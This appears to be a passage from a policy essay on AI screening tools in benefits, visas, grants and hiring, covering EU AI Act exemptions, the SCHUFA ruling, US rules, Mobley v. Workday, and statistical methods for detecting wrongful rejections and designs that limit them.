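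EU lawmakers have gone further for consumer disputes settled out of court. Under amendments from 2025, the parties must be told if a dispute body uses automated means in its decision-making, and they can ask for a human review of the outcome. The Commission explains that these rules cover actions that influence whether the body accepts a dispute, but not purely administrative or technical tasks.

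#### Benefits and recruitment

The draft is stricter about benefits. An AI that only evaluates eligibility is high-risk even if an official decides whether to pay. Ranking applications for income support by priority is also high-risk where money or staff time is limited, because it affects whether and when people get help. The Commission therefore accepts that ordering cases can change their outcomes, contrary to premise 4.

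A tool that flags benefit applications for possible errors or fraud is also high-risk, even though a case handler then takes over. The Commission reasons that a flag can lead to closer scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for incomplete forms. If an AI detects that a pay slip is missing, that looks like a completeness check, but if it detects that the pay slip and the form give different amounts, it has found a possible inaccuracy, which looks high-risk. A defender of the distinction could say that comparing the amounts is a step towards evaluating the claim, while detecting a missing document isn't. But in both cases the applicant may get much the same letter and lose the benefit if she doesn't answer.

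In recruitment, a system isn't exempt just because it applies an objective criterion. The Commission classes a system that tests whether would-be pilots meet an eyesight threshold as high-risk, because the result determines which jobs they can have. A tool that looks up a lawyer's membership number in the bar's register is exempt, because it only reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and staff handle any problem. Yet a candidate could lose the job over an unconfirmed membership, just as they could over poor eyesight.

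#### Screening outside the list

Some of the screening that most influences judgments of merit may not need an exemption. Annex III's list is exhaustive and doesn't include research grants, so the "la Caixa" filter, which predicts the scores experts would give a proposal, probably isn't high-risk, even though a tool that ranks applications for unemployment support is.

In medicine, by contrast, emergency patient triage is on the list of high-risk uses. Many medical devices that use AI are also high-risk under separate product-safety rules, to which the Article 6(3) exemption doesn't apply, so a developer couldn't avoid those rules by describing a skin-lesion tool as a preparatory step.

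### What removes the exemption

Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from being classified as high-risk. The Commission explains that the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Human involvement can help show that the AI's task is narrow or preparatory, but it can't turn an assessment of eligibility into a clerical task. The draft is stricter on this point than many institutions, which treat the final human reviewer as the main safeguard.

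A system that profiles people loses the exemption even if its task meets one of the four conditions. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Using people's age to predict whether they will overstay a visa would be profiling, but sorting them by age isn't necessarily. Checking for a signature normally doesn't involve evaluating the person.

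An AI system can also lose its exemption when it is linked to others. Suppose an agency buys one AI tool that extracts income from pay slips, a second that compares the income with the limit, and a third that drafts a recommendation. The first might be exempt on its own, but the Commission would assess all three together if their joint output materially influenced the decision. Otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by splitting one high-risk system into several harmless-looking parts.

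This applies even if one part isn't AI. In one of the draft's examples, an AI calculates overstay rates by route and season, and a set of fixed rules uses them to flag individual travellers. The combination is high-risk, even though neither part is on its own. A procedural tool used alongside a high-risk system can stay exempt only if it is separable from that system and doesn't supply it with anything that materially influences the examination of a case.

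#### Providers decide for themselves

The provider judges whether its own system qualifies, without needing prior approval. It must write down the system's purpose, which condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile people. National authorities can ask for this document, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping this duty in 2025, but it remains in the amended text on the Commission's *Article 49* page. Registrations in migration and law enforcement go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, so a visa applicant probably couldn't use the database to find out that an AI had checked her form.

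The high-risk rules for Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. Also from 2 December 2027, certain users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before putting the systems to use, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission's draft sets a final deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities already use.

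### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must also provide safeguards, which generally include a chance to get a human to intervene and to contest the decision.

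An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person make the decision. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described the method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the decisions.

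The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, because the bank that made the lending decision couldn't explain it, and SCHUFA, which could, would say it had decided nothing. In a February 2025 case, the Court confirmed that people can demand a useful explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a score.

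The judgment undermines the idea that a preliminary output can't be a decision because someone else acts later, but it leaves open how heavily they must rely on that output. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. At "la Caixa", by contrast, reviewers reinstated 38% of the proposals the AI flagged in 2025, so a court might find that they didn't rely on its flags heavily enough.

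Applying SCHUFA to completeness checks takes some extrapolation, since the score was a prediction about a person and a missing signature isn't. But suppose an AI marks forms as incomplete and a clerk relies entirely on the mark, rejecting every marked form without opening it. If people lose their benefits as a result, there is a good argument that the AI's mark is the decision, even if the AI Act exempts the tool. Article 22 also applies to software that isn't AI, such as a simple program that rejects late forms.

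EU lawmakers may make automated decisions easier to justify. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. Under the new wording, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This change is in a separate proposal and wasn't part of the AI amendments of July 2026. The proposed text wouldn't reverse SCHUFA, because it keeps the concept of a decision based solely on automated processing.

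Britain changed its version with a 2025 law, under which a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations may make most such decisions if they provide safeguards. The stricter rules now mainly protect sensitive data, such as health records.

### American tests

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. US rules differ by state and by who uses the system, and many depend on the AI's role in the decision.

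| Rule | AI it covers | Whether a human reviewer takes the AI outside the rule |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes, if the review is real |
| California employment regulations | Makes an employment decision or helps a person make one | No |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Not by itself |
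| Federal guidance on high-impact AI | Produces output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Only if the output is no longer a principal basis |

California's privacy regulations cover businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education or healthcare. From January 2027, these businesses must tell people about the technology beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations don't apply if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

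A recruiter who simply clicks "reject" on everything the AI rejects wouldn't meet this standard, but one who reads the applications would, even if the AI's advice still sways her, as it did the screeners at MIT Solve. The regulations therefore address missing human review much better than they address reviewers' deference to the AI.

California's separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are broader. They apply the state's discrimination law to any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one, including searches of CVs for particular terms. An employer can still be liable even if a recruiter made the final choice.

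Colorado's 2024 act came closest to the counterfactual idea of influence. It counted an AI output as a "substantial factor" if the output helped make a consequential decision and could alter the outcome. But the act also exempted systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", much as the EU does. A tool that wrongly reports a missing document can alter the outcome while performing such a task, so the definition could cover a tool that the exemption excludes. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026 and kept debating how to rewrite it.

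The federal test comes from an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. The memo requires federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, such as testing it before use and assessing its effects. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo covers federal agencies' own use of AI, so it doesn't directly govern the systems states use to run Medicaid or SNAP.

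Under tests based on reliance, a simple check can count as more influential than a risk score. If an official refuses a form because the AI found no signature, the AI's output is the whole basis for the refusal, whereas an official who refuses a benefit on the merits may weigh a dozen facts, of which an AI's risk score is only one. A narrow check can be decisive because a single finding is enough to stop the case, although EU lawmakers presumed that a narrow task has little influence.

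### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether the maker of screening software can be liable when employers use it to reject applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through systems that Workday supplies to employers, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

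Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers control the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let much of the case go ahead. She rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it their traditional job of screening out applicants.

The judge distinguished between software that applies an employer's criteria by rote and software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Mobley had plausibly alleged the second kind. Her reasoning might therefore protect a tool that only checks whether an applicant has attached a licence, much as the EU's exemption does. Mobley's rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no person read his application, but it doesn't show which kind of software rejected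 him, since a fixed rule can also run at that hour.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. In July 2025 the judge extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought.

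These rulings show that a company can face liability for screening applicants even if it never makes the final hiring decision. They did not decide whether the software discriminates. At that stage the judge had to decide only whether Mobley's allegations were plausible and whether the applicants' claims were similar enough to handle together.

### Does a completeness check leave the outcome alone?

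The EU presumes that restricting AI to procedural checks limits its influence. Evidence from benefit programmes counts against this as a general rule, because many qualified people lost their benefits after missing interviews or not returning forms, even though the substance of their cases hadn't changed.

The best reply is that the office in the draft's example returns forms rather than refusing them. If the AI overlooks an attachment, the applicant can point this out or resend it, whereas a refusal may leave her with only an appeal.

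Returning an application that an AI wrongly marks as incomplete does less harm than refusing it. In an invented example, an AI wrongly marks 20 of 1,000 complete applications as incomplete, and all 20 would have succeeded. If the office refuses them, 20 people lose out. If it returns them and three quarters of the applicants respond in time, five lose out, so the AI changes the outcome of 0.5% of applications instead of 2%. Three quarters is roughly the share of households in San Francisco that soon regained their food assistance.

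How far it falls depends on things the AI doesn't control, such as how clear the letter is and whether the deadline keeps running in the meantime, as it does at the European Court of Human Rights.

Returning an application can have the same effect as refusing it. Under the EU's Visa Code, an application for a short-stay visa is inadmissible if the form, passport, photograph, fingerprints or fee is missing. The consulate must then return the papers and refund the fee without examining the application. The applicant may try again, but she should normally apply at least 15 days before the trip. If she applies three weeks before her sister's wedding and the form comes back after ten days, she is too late to meet that limit, even though the consulate has never officially refused her a visa.

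A defender of the exemption could still attribute this to the Visa Code, since a careful clerk would have returned the same form on the same day. That defence is fair, because it would make little sense to put every program that checks for empty boxes through the full high-risk procedure just because the deadline is harsh.

But the defence works only if the AI is accurate or its mistakes are easy to correct, and a provider doesn't have to show either to claim the exemption. Under the Commission's draft, a system that meets one of the four conditions gets no separate assessment of whether it poses a risk. The draft adds that the conditions must be read narrowly, with material influence in mind, so an authority might still challenge a tool that wrongly turned many people away. The authority would need figures on errors and on what happened to the applicants, which the self-assessment described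 in the draft doesn't include.

In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, EU lawmakers warn that biased eligibility or risk-scoring tools for permits and licences can effectively keep some groups out of public services. They give this as an example of bias in systems that aren't high-risk. The amendments allow providers and users of such systems to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. The provider of an exempt form checker could therefore test whether it misreads some groups' documents more often, but the permission doesn't require the provider to do so.

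## How to find wrongful rejections and limit them

Even an institution that wants to count its wrongful rejections usually can't, because it never learns how the rejected cases would have ended. Suppose a funder's AI passes 600 of 1,000 applications and the panel funds 90 of them. If none of the other 400 were fundable, the AI's recall, the share of fundable applications it passed, would be 100%. If 40 were fundable, its recall would be 69%, but the funder's records would look the same.

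The funder sees the check's mistakes only when weak applications get through and reviewers complain about the wasted time. The natural response is to make the check stricter. Any resulting harm falls on applicants who are wrongly rejected, and reviewers never see their proposals.

### Why accuracy on passed cases misleads

Machine learning researchers call this the selective-labels problem. A label is the outcome a model is supposed to predict, such as whether a borrower repays. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives two examples. A lender observes repayment only if it makes the loan, and an employer observes job performance only if it hires the candidate.

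A model can therefore look good on the accepted cases and do badly on the rest. Researchers who tested credit-lending algorithms on approved applicants got a misleading picture of how accurate and fair the algorithms were for all applicants, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of person, and everyone it accepts turns out well, but its data contain nothing about anyone else, however long it runs.

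Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. A negative scan is like a rejection at the screening stage, because it usually isn't checked with a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 people.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers if everyone had a biopsy |
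|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five cancers found among them represent about 50. Including the estimated cancers among patients who had no biopsy, the scan caught about 67 of 117, or 57%.

A single biopsy result can change the corrected figure substantially, because each biopsy in the second row represents ten patients. The estimate would be 77% if those 40 biopsies had found two cancers and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected figure of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

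The problem also affects medical AI. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, found that verification bias was the most common source of bias, because researchers could generally confirm the diagnosis only for nodules that surgeons had removed. AI models trained and tested on those patients probably score better than they would in ordinary practice.

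### Three ways to uncover the errors

#### Parallel run

In a parallel run, the AI checks real cases while the institution goes on deciding them as before.

1. Staff process every case in the usual way, without seeing the AI's results.
2. The AI checks the same cases, and the institution stores its verdicts.
3. After the merits decisions, an analyst lists the cases that succeeded although the AI would have stopped them.
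4. Staff read those cases to find out what went wrong. If there are more than a limit set beforehand, the institution changes the check or drops it.

This is how "la Caixa" discovered that its filter would have removed a grant winner. The run saves no staff time while it lasts, but the AI may cost little to add.

A parallel run can still miss errors if clerks already screen the cases, since the cases they reject don't get merits decisions either. The run then shows which cases the AI would reject after the clerks passed them, but not which cases the clerks were wrong to reject. To find those, the institution would have to let a sample of cases skip the clerks' check. The results also go out of date when the institution retrains the AI or applicants change how they write.

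#### Random sample of rejected cases

Once the AI is in use, the institution can send some of its rejections on to the merits stage anyway.

1. After any human rescues, a random draw picks some of the remaining rejections.
2. Those cases join the others at the merits stage, with nothing to mark them out.
3. The deciders judge them as usual, and a case that succeeds gets its grant or benefit.
4. The share that succeeds is an estimate of the share of wrongful rejections.

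The sample of rejected cases has to be random. Appeal results can't replace it, because people who appeal differ from those who give up and may have stronger cases or just better lawyers. The standard correction for verification bias doesn't solve this problem, since it assumes that only the test result affects who gets checked.

An incomplete application is harder to sample because a panel can't judge a missing budget, so the office would first have to ask for it. Sampling is also difficult in medicine, because doctors can't take biopsies from healthy-looking patients just to measure a tool's errors. The draw gives some rejected applicants another chance that none would otherwise get, which is a reason to use it even if it seems unfair to those left out.

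#### Blind human re-review

A cheaper method is to have people repeat the check without knowing what the AI found.

1. Someone mixes rejected cases with passed ones and removes the AI's marks and reasons.
2. Reviewers apply the same requirements to each case.
3. Where a reviewer and the AI disagree, another person settles it, without knowing which verdict came from the AI.
4. The institution reinstates the cases that the AI wrongly stopped.

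The MIT Solve experiment gives a good reason to hide the AI's verdict, since screeners who saw it moved towards it.

Re-reviewing a rejection takes about as long as a person would need for the original check, which may be a minute for a signature. It works well when the reviewer can settle the question by looking, but less well for a filter that predicts merit, because a quick second opinion is not a decision on the merits. At "la Caixa", two reviewers confirmed the removal of a flagged proposal that won a grant in the ordinary process.

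Blind re-review measures how often the AI misapplies the rule, while sending rejected cases to the merits stage can also show the effect of the rule itself. Suppose the Portuguese scheme rejects a homeowner because her property extract is seven months old. A blind reviewer would agree with the AI, because the limit is six months. But a merits reviewer who set that limit aside might find that the homeowner qualifies in every other way. An institution that used both methods could tell how many people were stopped by the AI's errors and how many by the officials' own rule.

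### How many rejections to check

Suppose an institution sends 300 randomly chosen rejections to the merits stage and none succeeds. The AI may still be rejecting some cases wrongly. If 1% of all its rejections were wrongful, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That is not low enough to rule out a 1% error rate by the usual standard, a two-sided test at the 5% level.

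Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3/*n*. (The three comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) With 10,000 rejections, a 1% error rate would mean 100 people wrongly turned away.

How serious an error rate among rejections is depends on how many deserving cases there were. In an invented example, an institution gets 12,000 applications. The AI rejects 10,000 and passes 2,000, of which 500 succeed. If 100 of the rejected applications would also have succeeded, the error rate among rejections is 1%, but the AI's recall is 500 out of 600, or 83%, so one in six deserving applicants loses out.

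The table shows what the institution could conclude from samples of different sizes, if it found no errors in any of them.

| Rejections sampled | Highest plausible error rate | Wrongful rejections in 10,000 | Lowest plausible recall | Extra work at the merits stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 63% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 83% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 94% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 98% | 150% |

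(The last two rows slightly overstate the possible errors, because the samples cover a large part of all the rejections.)

Reviewing a sample of 300 is feasible here and would reveal a very bad filter. Showing that the filter is very good would take more work than judging the 2,000 passed cases. The institution could spread the sample over several years, provided that the AI and the applicants didn't change much over that time.

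Small programmes remove too few proposals to show by sampling that mistakes are rare. "la Caixa" removed 76 in 2025. If it had sent all of them to the experts and none had won funding, the long-run error rate could still have been about 4%. A funder of that size can still learn a lot from each mistake it finds.

### Designs that leave the AI less influence

Since measurement will miss some errors, institutions also need designs in which an error does less damage.

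| Design | Influence that remains | Cost in staff time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way screening | Delay, and perhaps suspicion, for cases the AI doesn't pass | People decide every case the AI doesn't pass | Faster decisions in Canada and the US, but uneven waits in Canada |
| Return for correction, with the deadline preserved | Applicants who never respond | A notice and a second check | In San Francisco, people with more time to rebook an interview kept their benefits more often |
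| Recall target | Deserving cases that still fall below the threshold | More weak cases at the merits stage | A cautious threshold at "la Caixa" cost one grant in the trial |
| Rescue by any single reviewer | Errors that every reviewer misses | Two quick reads per flagged case at "la Caixa" | 65 rescues there changed no grants, and reviewers missed the one winner |
| Stated reasons and appeal | People who don't appeal, or appeal too late | Writing reasons and hearing appeals | Some people get errors reversed, but it can take months |

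#### One-way screening in Canada

One-way screening gives the strongest protection against wrongful rejection by AI, since the AI can't reject anyone. Canada's system for visitor visas from abroad is a large example. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration describes how it works:

1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out complex applications, such as those from people with a criminal conviction. These go to an officer in the usual way.
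2. A model built from thousands of past decisions sorts the remaining applications into three tiers.
3. The simplest tier automatically passes the eligibility check. Officers assess the other two tiers themselves.

An officer then screens the simplest tier for security and criminality, may reconsider eligibility, and makes the final decision. IRCC reports that the system assesses the eligibility of simple files 87% faster. Some other Canadian tools go further, such as the one for electronic travel authorisations, which the Government of Canada says also gives final approval in some cases.

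Officers recheck 10% of the simplest tier each day, according to an internal document that the committee cites. This sample covers the AI's passes, which makes sense when the AI can't reject anyone. It can reveal people the AI wrongly passed, but not what happened to those it left for an officer.

The best evidence on that group comes from a similar tool for people in Canada whose spouse or partner sponsors them for permanent residence. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) compared applications that passed automatically with those that officers assessed by hand.

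| | Automatic pass | Assessed by an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 7.7 months | 9.5 months |
| Applications finalised | 67% | 51% |

The department had planned to move some of the staff time it saved to the manual cases so that both groups would wait about equally long, but it didn't check whether this happened. It knew that it was finishing the automatic cases sooner than the manual ones to meet rising admission targets, but it had no plan to reduce the gap. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to manual assessment, and these applicants waited twice as long for a decision.

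The auditors acknowledge that the manual cases may have been slower because they were more complicated, but found that the department hadn't examined how much complexity contributed to the delay. Their comparison also can't show whether the manual cases waited longer than they would have without the tool. The department told the parliamentary committee that officers approve the vast majority of manual cases, so for most of these couples any harm would be a longer wait.

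It is less clear whether officers are more suspicious of files that the AI doesn't pass. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's impact assessment for visitor visas, which states that officers don't see the triage rules or the system's analysis. That is a sensible precaution, but an officer who has to assess a file's eligibility can presumably tell that the system didn't approve it. The paper also found little detail in the assessment on how routing affects the processing of applications. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that no independent review has tested whether this triage produces uneven outcomes.

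One test is to send a random share of the simplest files to officers without the automatic pass. IRCC already redirects some of these files for full human review. If officers refused many of the test files, either the tool was too lenient or the missing pass made officers more sceptical. A second, blind review could help show which.

#### The American fast track for disability claims

The US Social Security Administration has run a fast track for disability claims, Quick Disability Determinations, nationwide since February 2008. It uses a statistical model to flag claims that are very likely to succeed and for which medical evidence is easy to get. The state office assigns each flagged claim to an experienced examiner within one working day of receiving it. The examiner applies the same standard as for any other claim and may refuse it.

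*Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022) reports that the model flagged 7.1% of cases in fiscal 2020. Those cases took 27 days on average, compared with 113 days for the rest. The model also seems to find people who badly need a quick answer. Among adults who applied in fiscal 2015 and eventually got benefits, 32% of those on the fast track died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others.

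Koudou and Dely don't test whether the fast track slows the other cases down, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The average wait across all cases was about 107 days. Everyone would have waited about that long without the fast track if examiners had the same total capacity and every case took the same amount of work. On those assumptions, the fast track saved flagged applicants about 80 days and delayed the others by about six. The real delay was probably smaller, because claims with evidence ready would have moved quickly anyway.

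The delay for the other cases grows with the share of cases on the fast track. If half the cases were on it and staff capacity stayed the same, each day saved for one group would add a day for the other. Automation can avoid this by saving staff time, as Canada intended, but only if the institution uses that time on the slower cases.

Examiners' suspicion of the cases an AI leaves unmarked probably also depends on how large a share those cases are. When the model flags only 7% of claims, most claims have no flag, so an examiner can't infer much from the lack of one. If the AI passed 90% of cases, the remaining 10% would look like problem cases.

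One-way screening also saves less work than a filter that rejects. It suits visas or benefit renewals, where many cases are routine and succeed. A funder that supports one proposal in twenty would gain little from it, because people would still have to read the weak proposals even if the strong ones passed early.

#### Returning incomplete cases

Some checks must be able to stop a case. Nobody can assess an income without proof of it, for example. When a check does stop a case, the office can return the application, name the missing document and keep the original filing date, much as American federal courts do with defective filings.

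Allowing corrections means the office must send a notice and check the form again, and some people may file an empty form just to meet the deadline. A time limit on corrections, say 30 days, would deal with most of that. An online service could also run the check before the applicant submits the form, while she still has her papers at hand. This would prevent some failures that clerks used to find weeks later.

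The AI's remaining influence is on people who don't respond, so the office should count them and follow up with them, even though it never formally refused them.

#### Recall targets and rescue

An institution can set the threshold of a scoring filter to protect recall, the share of deserving cases that pass. It might require that at least 99% of them pass, then use a parallel run to find the strictest threshold that achieves this. "la Caixa" had no such target, but its rule that three models must agree also helps limit wrongful rejections, because it flags fewer proposals. However, the experts then have to review more weak proposals.

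A recall target is hard to verify. By the rule of three, even if all 300 deserving cases in a parallel run passed, the true recall could still be 99%. To show even that, a programme that funds 30 projects a year would need ten years of results with no wrongful rejections. It could instead measure recall on a larger group, such as every proposal that experts scored well, but recall for that group may differ from recall for the funded proposals.

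Letting any single reviewer rescue a case helps most when reviewers notice different things. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 60% of wrongful rejections. If their judgements are independent, they rescue 84% of these cases when either can act alone, but only 36% when both must agree. If they always reach the same judgement, they rescue 60% under either rule, so the second reviewer adds nothing. A funder could rescue more wrongly rejected cases with the same two reviews by choosing reviewers from different fields and hiding the AI's verdict from at least one of them.

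#### Reasons and appeals

To appeal a rejection, an applicant needs to know what to dispute. This is easier when the reason is a missing signature than when it is a prediction that her proposal is unlikely to be funded.

Canadian visa refusals show how unhelpful a stated reason can be, even when an officer makes the decision. Das and colleagues also studied Reddit discussions among applicants, who aren't a representative group. One applicant described a friend who had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The officer refused the visa partly because of insufficient funds. Applicants compared such cases to guess how much money would have been enough.

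Canada has since begun sending officers' notes with refusals of visitor visas and several other permits. The PIE News, which covers international education, quoted a critic who found the early examples "disappointingly brief and surface-level". For a procedural check, a useful reason can be short, but it needs to name the requirement, the document and what the AI failed to find there. Software can easily record all of that.

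Handling appeals takes less staff time than reviewing every rejection, because staff only look at the cases people contest. But many errors are missed because not everyone who is wrongly rejected appeals. Marie Noon, the former bank manager in Michigan, needed months to get her Medicaid back and nearly gave up. Someone who is ill or can't read the notice may never appeal. An institution can find some of these people by also reviewing a random sample of rejections. If staff find that the AI misreads one kind of payslip, they can reopen every rejection that involved it, including those of people who never complained.
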